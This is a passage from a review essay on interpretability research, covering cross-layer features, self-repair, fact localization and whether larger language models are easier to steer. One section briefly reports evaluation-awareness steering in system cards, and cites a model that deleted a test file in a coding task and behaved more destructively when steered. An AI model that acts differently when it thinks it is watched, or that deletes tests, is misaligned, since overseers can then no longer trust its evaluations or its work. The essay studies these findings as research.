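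spread over tokens = average variance for one feature, tokens pooled / variance with all features pooled

spread within a token = average variance for one feature on one token / average variance for one feature, tokens pooled

Suppose a feature of a 12-layer model is active at layer 3 on one token and equally active at layer 9 on another. Pooled over both tokens, the variance of its layer is 9. If the activations of all features together are spread evenly over the 12 layers, their variance is 11.9, so the feature's spread over tokens is 9/11.9, or 76%. Its spread within a token is zero, because it is active at only one layer on each token. A feature equally active at both layers on both tokens would also have a spread over tokens of 76%, but its spread within a token would be 100%, because its variance on each token would equal its pooled variance of 9.

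Lawson and colleagues found that a typical feature appears at many layers over a large sample of text, but is mostly active at a single layer on any one token. The spread across layers was between 54% and 88% over tokens, but only about 1% to 10% within a token. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

This result partly supports each side of the debate. When a feature appears at different layers on different tokens, an edit at one layer might change it on some tokens and miss it on others. But on a given token, the feature does seem to appear at a particular layer. Lawson and colleagues measured activations and made no edits, so they did not test whether that layer is where an edit works.

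The design may also make features seem to be active at fewer layers than they are. The encoder keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so it can drop a feature whose direction is still present in the residual stream. Directions also drift from layer to layer. When the team converted each layer's vectors with the tuned lens before encoding them, the spread across layers within a token rose, although the spread over tokens fell to about 40%. Separate copies of the same feature for different layers could also have made features seem active at fewer layers, but the team found few pairs of features with nearly the same decoder direction.

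### Larger models

In larger Pythia models, the residual-stream vectors of adjacent layers pointed in more similar directions, and the spread over tokens generally increased. A second measure of spread, the entropy of the distribution over layers, rose slightly with size. A third measure, the share of layers at which a feature was active on more than 10,000 of 10 million tokens, did not rise.

Depth may explain much of this. Pythia 70M has 6 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24. If the same processing is spread over more layers, each layer changes the vector less, and neighbouring layers look more alike regardless of the number of parameters. Comparing Pythia 410M with 1.4B, which both have 24 layers, would be more informative than the trend over the whole family.

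The work is from 2024 and covers small models. The team saw similar patterns with multi-layer SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, but those SAEs left 21% and 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8% to 11% for the Pythia models.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) provide a partial check with ordinary SAEs in a later study, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They measured how strongly each feature's decoder direction lines up with the encoder directions of all features at the next layer, and what share of this coupling goes to the five strongest links. For ordinary SAEs, the share rose from 0.206 in GPT-2 Small (124M parameters) to 0.231 in GPT-2 Large (774M), and from 0.195 in Pythia 160M to 0.231 in Pythia 1B. The larger models had larger dictionaries, which could have spread the coupling across more features, so dictionary size alone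 does not explain the rise. The result agrees with the finding that neighbouring layers become more alike, but it covers models only up to about the same size and has the same problem with depth.

### Matching features between layers

Another way to follow features is to train a separate SAE at each layer and pair the most similar features. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) did this with the Gemma Scope SAEs and found many matches between adjacent layers. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, warn that the matches probably depend on the SAEs sharing a random seed, which sets their initial weights. DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Two SAEs that start with the same directions can end up with similar features partly for that reason.

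The features an SAE learns depend a good deal on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer and the same data, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 features. These were TopK SAEs on MLP outputs. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations shared more of their features, so the figures may not carry over to Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs.

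Using a different seed for each layer's SAE would make matches understate how much two layers have in common. If two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds share only 30% of their features, a 30% match between different layers could mean that the layers represent the same features. Researchers therefore need to compare SAEs both across layers and across seeds. A multi-layer SAE avoids the matching step, although its dictionary still depends on its seed.

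### Features that span layers

A multi-layer SAE requires a feature to have the same direction at every layer. A crosscoder drops this requirement. It reads the vectors x₁ to x_N from N layers together, computes one list of activations, and rebuilds every layer from that list:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_N x_N + b)

x̂ₙ = Dₙf + cₙ, for every layer n

Each feature has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction at each layer. The length of each direction indicates how much the feature contributes at that layer. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) uses the same measure to locate features among parallel streams within a layer.

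According to the survey, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) found in the original crosscoder report that many features had substantial decoder directions at most layers, and that those directions drifted from one layer to the next. They considered this consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with an early layer forming a feature that later layers amplify. The two are hard to distinguish with a crosscoder, because its single activation for each feature does not show at which layer the feature became active. Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design and abandoned it partly for this reason.

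A cross-layer transcoder predicts what the MLPs write instead of rebuilding the stream. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

predicted MLP output at layer n = sum of contributions from features that read at layers 1 to n

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues (2025), first-layer transcoder features that write to several layers replace a chain of seven steps. This makes the description much shorter, but it does not prove that the model skips the steps. Training penalizes the transcoder for using many features, and one feature that writes to seven layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of seven features.

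Kaneko and colleagues link the layers through their features. Their method, sparse-to-sparse learning, first trains an encoder and decoder at each layer to predict the next layer's residual-stream vector. It then works backwards from the output. The last layer's features are trained to reproduce the model's predicted probabilities. At each earlier layer, the decoder predicts the next layer's vector, and the next layer's encoder turns that prediction into features. Training reduces the difference between these features and those the same encoder computes from the real vector.

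The team compared the method with seven others on eight models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. They steered by adjusting features at every layer at once, setting the strength so that each method changed the model's output probabilities by the same amount. The table gives results for GPT-2 Medium. An output-trained SAE is one whose training also penalises changes to the model's predictions. The sentiment shift is the average change in the probability that a classifier rates the text as positive.

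| Method | Share of coupling in the five strongest links | Sentiment shift |
|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder for all layers | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.212 | 0.139 |
| Output-trained SAE | 0.305 | 0.171 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.334 | 0.160 |
| Crosscoder | 0.352 | 0.167 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.494 | 0.186 |

Sparse-to-sparse learning gave the largest steering effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. This steering result is weaker evidence because the method trains directly for links between layers. Ablation is a fairer test, in which the researchers zeroed up to eight of the most active features at a layer and measured how far the output moved from the original model's. Averaged over layers, the shift was 0.216 for sparse-to-sparse features and 0.185 for output-trained SAEs. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders scored lower than sparse-to-sparse learning on every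 model, so building features to span layers did not by itself give them the largest causal effect.

The steering results also suggest that some of the advantage of sparse-to-sparse learning may come from training on the output rather than from linking the layers. Output-trained SAEs treat layers separately, yet they steered better than crosscoders in 14 of the 16 combinations. Because every method steered at all layers, the experiment cannot show that an edit at a single layer would have failed.

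Kaneko and colleagues followed the links in GPT-2 Large and found a feature for positive evaluations that kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. Other features split in two, merged or faded out. The shared encoder's poor results also suggest that layers do not simply hold the same features in the same form. If features change this much between layers, an edit would need a different direction at each layer, and a direction that fails five layers later may fail because the feature has changed rather than disappeared.

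### Self-repair

When several layers contribute to a result, removing one contribution may do little harm, and later layers may also change their output in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, though most ablations affected only a few later layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, leaving out anything it does through later layers. Then

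self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, mostly for heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Possibly 30% of it came from the model's final normalisation step rather than from computation in later layers. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, and this step then scales up what is left.

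Ablating one layer at a time maps processing less reliably when the rest of the model compensates for the loss, which is called self-repair, but this problem may be smaller in large models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six Pythia models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They removed the attention heads that retrieve "Mary" until the heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits. In Pythia 410M, the rest of the model made up about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the loss. In Pythia 12B, it made up only about 0.12, so about 0.38 of the loss reached the output.

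Most of the repair in the small model came from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict. When the retrieval heads contribute less, these heads suppress less. Suppression lowered the answer's logit by 1.1 in Pythia 410M but by only 0.2 in Pythia 12B, so reducing it could restore less in the larger model. The larger model's other attention heads also compensated less. The study covers one task and removes attention heads, not SAE features. If the pattern holds more widely, an ablation with little effect is weak evidence that a layer is unused in a small model, but stronger evidence in a large one. Single edits would also look more effective in larger models, even if those models' features were no better separated.

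Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on to make repairs. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two MLP neurons in each model that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these neurons in steps and measured the contribution of directions in later layers:

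contribution = own part + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the opposite signal. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 changed steadily with λ, whereas a component that responds only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. In 52 of these, γ was negative, so the direction already opposed the neurons' signal before any edit and opposed it less as the signal weakened.

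If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is ordinary processing in later layers, and it counteracts an edit in proportion to the edit's size. But their study also provides some of the best evidence that processing is concentrated. A single neuron in layer 18 of Llama 3 8B accounted for more than half of the effect, which is hard to reconcile with every layer contributing a little.

### Locating a fact and editing it

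The best-known evidence that an edit can work in a different layer from the processing it changes concerns model weights, not SAE features. Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model carries a fact. A researcher runs the model on "Paris is located in" and saves the internal vectors. The researcher then runs it again with random noise added to the word "Paris", so that the model no longer predicts "France", and copies saved vectors from a few adjacent layers into this noisy run. If the model predicts "France" again, those layers carry the fact.

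In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to estimate which layers of GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) store each of 652 facts. They then edited each fact at several layers with ROME, a method that changes one MLP weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should succeed more at layers with strong tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised this to 94.8%.

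The result is less clear-cut than these figures suggest. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects the gap between the last layer and the others. Hase and colleagues also tested harder cases, including erasing facts and using other editing methods. In these cases, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore a fact on noisy input, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Tests on a second model and a second dataset gave similar results.

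Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers have built up. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reaches a similar result for truthfulness. Edits optimised at 16 attention heads that an earlier method had picked out worked about as well as fine-tuning, but edits optimised at 16 randomly chosen heads were often just as effective.

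In the opposite failure, researchers find the right place but an edit there does not work. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics. Several layers write the sign along a shared direction, so if an edit misses some of them, those layers compensate for it. In a Qwen model, other unedited layers also made the minus sign less likely.

### Replies from the other side

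Optimised edits have more freedom than the edits in most steering studies. Training can find whatever change at a given layer produces the desired output, even one the model would never make itself, while adding a fixed SAE direction cannot. The success of random heads therefore shows that edits in many places can control a behaviour, but the effect of a feature edit may still depend on the layer.

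Some experiments with more limited edits support this reply. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) studies how an example sentence influences a model's choice between "gave Mary the book" and "gave the book to Mary". Information about the example's structure was readable in the steering vectors before layer 15. Part of the vector also records how unexpected the example was, yet changing that part had almost no effect at layer 10 and a clear effect at layer 15.

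Restricting an edit to the right layers can also have practical benefits. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used fine-tuning to correct the mistakes of AI agents. In a Qwen model, training only layers 24 to 31 changed 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million and left a similar need for intervention (0.225 against 0.205, where lower is better), with less loss of existing abilities. The researchers had also recorded in advance a prediction that the depth of the most influential layers would show where such edits work in other model families, but they dropped it when it failed.

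Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tested more directly whether an edit needs one particular layer or several. Morise combined 100 SAE features to make Gemma 2 9B ask one of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. With the strength tuned separately for each layer, 64% to 99.5% of the questions were of the intended kind after steering at layer 20, and 80% to 100% after steering at layer 31. The edit therefore worked at two layers a quarter of the network apart, but testing two layers doesn't show where the usable range ends. In Llama 3.1 8B, Morise added a direction at layer 16 and could still see its effect in SAE features at layers 20 to 31. This shows that the effect persisted, but not that the later layers helped to form the concept.

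Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, edited individual neurons in the outputs of attention heads to make models perform tasks such as translation. With fewer than 64 neurons, edits spread over many layers worked much better than edits at one layer. With 64 or more, one layer was enough. A better choice of layer might have narrowed the gap, because the single layer was a third of the way through the model, and the method mostly selected neurons in middle and later layers when it wasn't restricted to one layer. When the team steered Gemma 2 9B towards 150 concepts, using 256 neurons for each, almost none of the neurons were in the first third of the network.

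Processing may be more concentrated for some tasks than for others. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a model kept track of a state that changed according to the rules of one of two algebraic groups, each with eight elements. For one group, cutting a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect of editing the state. For the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and a route of four connections accounted for 69%. In both cases the state occupied only one or two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions, so a compact feature can depend on one connection or several.

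## The case that larger models are easier to edit

Gupta and colleagues found that when an edit removes part of a computation in Pythia, the rest of the network restores less of it in the larger models. If that holds generally, an edit of the same size should have a larger effect as models grow. Larger models also have wider residual streams, with room for directions that overlap less. They have learned concepts that small models lack, and because an edit cannot strengthen a concept that the model doesn't represent, more concepts should respond to edits in a larger model.

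### Edits of production models

This view owes much to a May 2024 demonstration in which Templeton and colleagues clamped an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed activation. The model began to describe itself as the bridge. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues had ablated an apostrophe feature in a small Pythia model, which mainly lowered the logit for a following "s". The contrast suggests that larger models have features for whole subjects, which one edit can bring out. But the two teams also used very different dictionaries and chose which examples to present, and neither made the same edit in models of several sizes.

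The demonstration with Claude has not been easy to repeat on smaller models. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes trying to make an open Llama model obsessed with the Eiffel Tower, which took much more tuning than the original demonstration suggests. It contrasts the success with Claude to the poor scores of SAE steering in AxBench, which tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Model size could explain the difference, but so could the choice of features, since Arad and colleagues nearly doubled the AxBench score at one layer of the 9B model by choosing features differently.

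Anthropic has since used such edits in safety tests before releasing models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, covers internal representations that track whether the model recognises a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the researchers steered against both SAE features and dense directions. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic also checked how well the features' natural activity predicted whether the model would mention the test on a given trial. The predictions were better than chance but weak, and weaker still when they used only the prompt. The features therefore explain a small part of the variation between trials, even though steering against them changes the average behaviour.

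Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and described it in the model's April 2026 system card. This time the vectors were dense directions. One came from prompts in which an AI agent recognises a test, minus matched prompts in which it doesn't. The other two concerned being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 equals the average length of the residual-stream vector in the middle layer. This was roughly the most they could apply before the model's text began to degenerate.

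The edits made the model somewhat more willing to help users with harmful requests and to obey harmful system prompts, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Control vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. Even with the edits, the model misbehaved less often than unedited Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes the results as in line with those for its previous models, so they are not evidence that edits became more effective from one generation to the next.

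The strength of 0.1 does not show that smaller edits are enough in larger models, either. Raj edited models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at 20% of the local vector length, but only one layer at a time. Edits at every layer add up in the residual stream, so a strength of 0.1 at each layer may produce a larger total change than Raj's single-layer edits.

Many concepts in these models respond to edits. Billa cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affect its behaviour. Such edits can also have side effects. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov recounts that steering Mythos Preview towards calm, positive emotions reduced its deliberation and increased destructive actions.

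Feature steering also can't edit a concept that the SAE has no feature for, however well the model represents it. In one transcript, Mythos Preview deleted a test file during a coding task, and another interpretability method suggested that the model was representing a grader. Anthropic found an SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and suspects that the SAE may have been too small to learn one. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the card, places this SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model. If larger models represent more concepts, they may need larger SAEs.

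The cards are good evidence that edits still work in some of the most capable models. But we can't tell from them whether larger size makes the edits work better, because Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models and the edits differ from one card to the next.

### More concepts respond in larger models

A team working on dense directions at the University of California San Diego and other institutions makes a broader claim, that newer and larger models were more steerable. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a nonlinear classifier on each layer's activations to recognise a concept. They then take the direction to which the classifier's output is most sensitive, scale it to length 1, and add a multiple of it at every layer. The claim about newer and larger models comes from the team's remarks in a university release about a later version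 of the work, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

Comparing newer, larger models with older, smaller ones does not isolate the effect of size, because a newer model may have had better data and more instruction tuning than an older one of the same size. The steering method also matters a great deal. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that appear impossible to steer can be steered after small changes in which tokens and layers supply the direction. A count of steerable concepts therefore partly measures how well the chosen method suits each model.

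The Pythia models avoid the first problem because their developers trained all of them on the same data in the same order. Billa measured 23 concepts with two possible answers in five Pythia models, using dense directions. The table uses linear accuracy, the share of prompts whose answer can be decoded with the output projection at a given layer. The steering effect is the increase in the probability of the target answer. Both figures are averages over concepts, using each concept's best layer.

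| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 12 | 24 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Mean peak linear accuracy | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Concepts with a peak above 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean steering effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation of accuracy and effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Billa calls a concept steerable if its peak linear accuracy exceeds 0.1. By that standard, the number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9 and then levels off after 2.8B parameters, where mean accuracy nearly levels off too. But this count is based on predicted steerability rather than successful edits. The prediction is also less reliable in the smallest model, where accuracy and effect correlate at only 0.42.

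The steering effect, the direct measure, is about 3.4 times as large in the 6.9B model as in the 160M model. Billa describes this as levelling off too, but the effect peaks at 410M, drops at 1B and then climbs again, including between 2.8B and 6.9B. Without the smallest model, there is no overall rise, because the 410M and 6.9B models differ by only 0.001. The effects are also small, with even the largest average below four percentage points.

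The number of layers may explain the dip at 1B. The 1B model has 16 layers, while the 410M model has 24, and the two shallowest models have the two smallest effects. A deeper model offers more chances to find a good layer to edit, and it may also divide its processing into stages that are easier to edit separately. Five models are too few to separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

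Larger models may also have more steerable concepts because they contain more knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, linear accuracy on the five main types of prompt was between 0.47 and 0.95 where the model answered correctly, and between 0 and 0.17 where it answered wrongly. A small model that cannot correctly classify an object as metal or wood will therefore score low on that concept, whatever the geometry of its residual stream. The extra knowledge in larger models is an advantage for anyone editing them, but it is different from having better-separated features.

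Billa's data also offer an indirect argument that larger models should have fewer collateral effects. To measure these, Billa ran 50 unrelated prompts with and without each edit and calculated how far the model's output probabilities moved (the KL divergence, which is zero if they do not change):

steering efficiency = increase in the target's probability / change on unrelated prompts

In Gemma 2 2B, the direction for mammals and birds had an efficiency of 13.8, compared with 2.6 for solids and liquids. Concepts with higher linear accuracy generally had higher efficiency, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 in three models. Linear accuracy rises with size in Pythia, so efficiency may rise too, though these correlations compare concepts within one model, not models of different sizes. Within Gemma 2 2B, the change on unrelated prompts depended almost entirely on the length of the added vector,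 with a correlation of 0.96. Larger models would therefore have fewer side effects mainly if they could be steered with vectors that are shorter relative to the length each model can tolerate.

### Steering cost and crowded directions

The main evidence on how large a push SAE features need comes from Khan and colleagues, who steered refusal-related features in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They define a feature's steering cost as the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. They tried coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. If a feature raises the refusal rate from 30% to 36% at a coefficient of 2 and to 43% at 3, its steering cost is 3. If 20 is not enough, the steering cost is recorded as more than 20. Because the grid is coarse, a feature that needs 5.1 is recorded as 10.

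For each layer, the team took the 300 features that were active more often on the safety prompts than on neutral text, then discarded those that hardly changed the model's output when clamped. This left 100 features at each layer tested in the 2B model. In the 9B model, it left 75 at layer 20 and 100 at layer 36.

The team's main finding is that, at layer 20, features whose decoder directions were close to others in the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients, and this pattern was stronger in the larger model. For each feature they calculated neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 nearest directions in the dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. The rank correlation between neighbour density and the coefficient needed was −0.288 in the 2B model and −0.546 in the 9B model.

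Khan and colleagues attribute this to overlap between features. Adding αd for one feature also moves the vector by about αc along any direction whose cosine similarity to d is c. With a coefficient of 3, the vector moves by about 1.2 along a neighbouring feature whose similarity is 0.4. If the neighbours also promote refusal, they contribute to the effect, while an isolated feature has to produce it alone. In a set of 73 features, the neighbours of those that needed small coefficients pointed towards refusal about 3.4 times as strongly as the neighbours of those that needed large ones.

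Independent work supports the idea that neighbouring features have similar effects. An SAE often splits one concept into several similar features, and Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that such features can have comparable steering effects even when their activation statistics differ widely. Including similar neighbours in the selected set raised success rates by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points in all 24 combinations of model (Gemma 2 2B or Llama 2 7B), task and selection method.

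Khan and colleagues interpret the stronger correlation in the 9B model as a sign that larger models develop more geometrically structured features. Dictionary size may explain part of the difference. When they replaced the 2B model's dictionary of about 16,000 features with one of about 65,000, the correlation at layer 20 strengthened from −0.288 to −0.435, closing more than half the gap with the 9B model without any change to the 2B model itself. The share of features that never reached the threshold was 12% with the smaller dictionary and 11% with the larger one, so dictionary size seems to have less effect on how hard features are to edit than on how well geometry predicts that difficulty.

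The result also fits badly with the idea that larger models are easier to edit because their features are better separated. Here the features that are easier to steer are the ones that overlap with others. If feature directions were further apart in larger models, neighbouring features would contribute less to each edit, and steering should become harder. The two advantages claimed for larger models, easier edits and more separate features, could therefore work against each other. In these data, density hardly changes with size. At layer 20 it averages 0.194 in the 2B model and 0.212 in the 9B model, and at the deeper layers where the two models can be compared it averages 0.178 and 0.180, respectively.

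### Matching layers between models of different depth

The comparison at layer 20 looks like good evidence that the larger model is easier to steer. In the 2B model, 12% of the features never reached the threshold, compared with 3% in the 9B model. Khan and colleagues call the larger model dramatically more steerable at the same absolute depth.

But layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B. The comparison is therefore between a late layer of the small model and a middle layer of the large one, and edits in both models failed more often in layers nearer the output. The 2B layer closest in relative depth to layer 20 of the 9B is layer 12 (12/26 = 46%), which the team did not test.

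Layer 22 of the 2B model (22/26 = 85%) and layer 36 of the 9B model (36/42 = 86%) are the one pair of tested layers at nearly the same relative depth. At these layers, 27% of features in the 2B model never reached the threshold, compared with 46% in the 9B model. The correlation between density and cost also reverses its trend, weakening from −0.512 in the 2B model to −0.327 in the 9B model.

A third way to match layers is by how many remain before the output. Layer 20 of the 2B and layer 36 of the 9B are both six layers from the end. This rule makes sense if an edit's effect depends mainly on how much processing remains, and it favours the small model even more.

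| Matching rule | Layers compared (2B, 9B) | Never reached the threshold (2B, 9B) | Correlation of density and cost (2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer index | 20, 20 | 12%, 3% | −0.288, −0.546 |
| Same relative depth | 22, 36 | 27%, 46% | −0.512, −0.327 |
| Same distance from the output | 20, 36 | 12%, 46% | −0.288, −0.327 |

A supporter of the claim could reply that someone editing a model can choose any layer, so the models should be compared at their best layers. Among the layers tested, that is again layer 20 in both, where the 9B model does better by 3% to 12%. But the team tested the 2B model only from 77% of its depth onwards, where edits tend to fail, while the 9B model's best result comes from its middle. Testing the 2B model's middle layers could remove the difference or confirm it.

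At layer 20, the 9B model had a lower failure rate than the 2B model but a higher average cost. Among features that reached the threshold, the average cost was 4.25 in the 9B model and 3.39 in the 2B, with a median of 3 in both. The higher average does not necessarily mean that the 9B model is harder to edit, because it includes difficult features of a kind that never reach the threshold in the 2B model and so are left out of its average. If the extra 9% of features that succeeded in the 9B model cost about 13 each, they would account for the whole difference. At the matched relative depth, however, the 9B model had more failures and a higher median cost, 5 compared with 3.

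The filter before the test raises a similar problem. Both models started with 300 candidates at layer 20, and 88 reached the threshold in the 2B model compared with 73 in the 9B, which puts the smaller model slightly ahead. But the sets of exactly 100 features suggest that the team capped their size. If so, dividing by the number of candidates gives the wrong rate.

Results also vary between models of similar size. Near the middle of the network, 3% of the features never reached the threshold in Gemma 2 9B, none in Llama 3.1 8B and 13% in Qwen3 8B. This spread is about as wide as the gap between the 2B and 9B models at layer 20, but it does not come from the models alone, because the dictionaries and SAE types also differed.

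### What the coefficient and the refusal rate measure

The effect of a given coefficient depends on the length of the residual-stream vector, which varies by layer. Khan and colleagues report lengths of about 75 at layer 22 of the 2B model and 188 at layer 24. Gemma Scope's decoder directions have length 1, so under the team's formula a coefficient of 3 changes the vector by 4% of its length at layer 22 and 1.6% at layer 24. Yet they attribute the incoherent text at layer 24 to its longer vectors, which they say make the same coefficients about 2.5 times as strong. That would be true only if their code multiplied the coefficient by the vector's length, a step missing from the formula. The two interpretations require opposite adjustments to the coefficient at deeper layers, and the comparison between 2B and 9B depends on which is right.

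Raw coefficients also vary widely between models of similar size. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used dense directions in three models with between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. When the direction came from a trained classifier, the workable coefficients in Llama 3.2 3B were less than a twentieth of those in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. In those two models, classifier directions needed coefficients about 20 times as large as difference-of-means directions did. With this much variation, the difference between median coefficients of 3 and 5 is too small to attribute to model size.

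The measurement of refusal adds another uncertainty. Khan and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". On a sample of 160 responses, this classifier was almost always right when it labeled a response a refusal, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals that a separate judge identified. It missed refusals worded differently, such as objections to a stereotype. If it misses the same share at every strength, a measured rise of 10 points corresponds to a true rise of about 17, and every estimate of the loss per point of added refusal is too high.

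Classifier errors could change the models' order only if they affected one model more than the other, which may happen because models of different sizes may refuse in different ways. If the classifier caught 70% of one model's refusals and 45% of the other's, the true refusal rate would have to rise by 14 points for the first model to reach the threshold and by 22 points for the second. The classifier also became less reliable as the steering coefficient grew, agreeing with the judge on 60% of responses at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20. The measurements are therefore least accurate for the features that are hardest to steer, since those need the largest coefficients.

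### Preference-trained vectors from 2B upwards

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of sizes. It trains dense steering vectors instead of computing them from averages. Each training example pairs a response that contains a concept with one that doesn't. Training makes the first response more likely when the vector is added, and the second more likely when the residual stream's component along that vector is removed. The score is the harmonic mean of AxBench's three grades (concept, instruction-following and fluency), each from 0 to 2, so a low grade on any one of them makes the score low.

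The vectors' scores rise with model size. At the better of the two layers reported for each Gemma 2 model, they scored 0.756 in the 2B and 0.892 in the 9B. They scored 1.230 in Gemma 3 12B and slightly more in the 27B. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method scales with model size. Of all the evidence here, their results look most like a steady trend.

Much of the rise in steering scores may come from larger models being better at the task. Asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.698 in the 2B model, 1.075 in the 9B and 1.486 in the 12B. Steering's score was 108% of prompting's in the 2B model and 83% in the 9B and 12B. Two of the three grades measure whether the model follows instructions and writes fluently, which larger models do better without any edit.

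The test also changed between the Gemma 2 models and the larger Gemma 3 models. The Gemma 2 models could write up to 128 tokens and the Gemma 3 models up to 768, and the team found that prompted models scored higher when they could write more. The Gemma 3 tests used fewer concepts, some of them revised, and gave each method 168 tuning runs instead of 72. Steering coefficients ranged from 20 to 400 for Gemma 3, compared with 2 to 50 for Gemma 2, so ranking the models by raw coefficient would have made the larger ones look much harder to steer.

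Comparisons within one generation avoid most of these changes, and they show much smaller gains. At the later of the two Gemma 2 layers, which are at similar relative depths (77% and 74%), the score rose from 0.606 in the 2B model to 0.624 in the 9B. The gain within Gemma 3 was about 0.04. When the team repeated runs with different random seeds, the highest scores differed by up to 0.05, so either gain could be noise. The score rose more at the earlier Gemma 2 layers, from 0.756 to 0.892, but those layers are at 38% and 48% of the depth, and each model was tested on a different list of concepts.

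The trend also depends on the kind of edit. Wu and colleagues used the same objective to train two other methods, which make more complex changes at four layers. LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the model's weight matrices, scored about 0.80 in the 2B model, 0.63 in the 9B and 0.95 in the 12B. LoReFT, which edits the residual stream at selected prompt tokens, fell from 0.76 in the 9B to 0.65 in the 12B, and further in the 27B. The team thinks more tuning might improve both methods.

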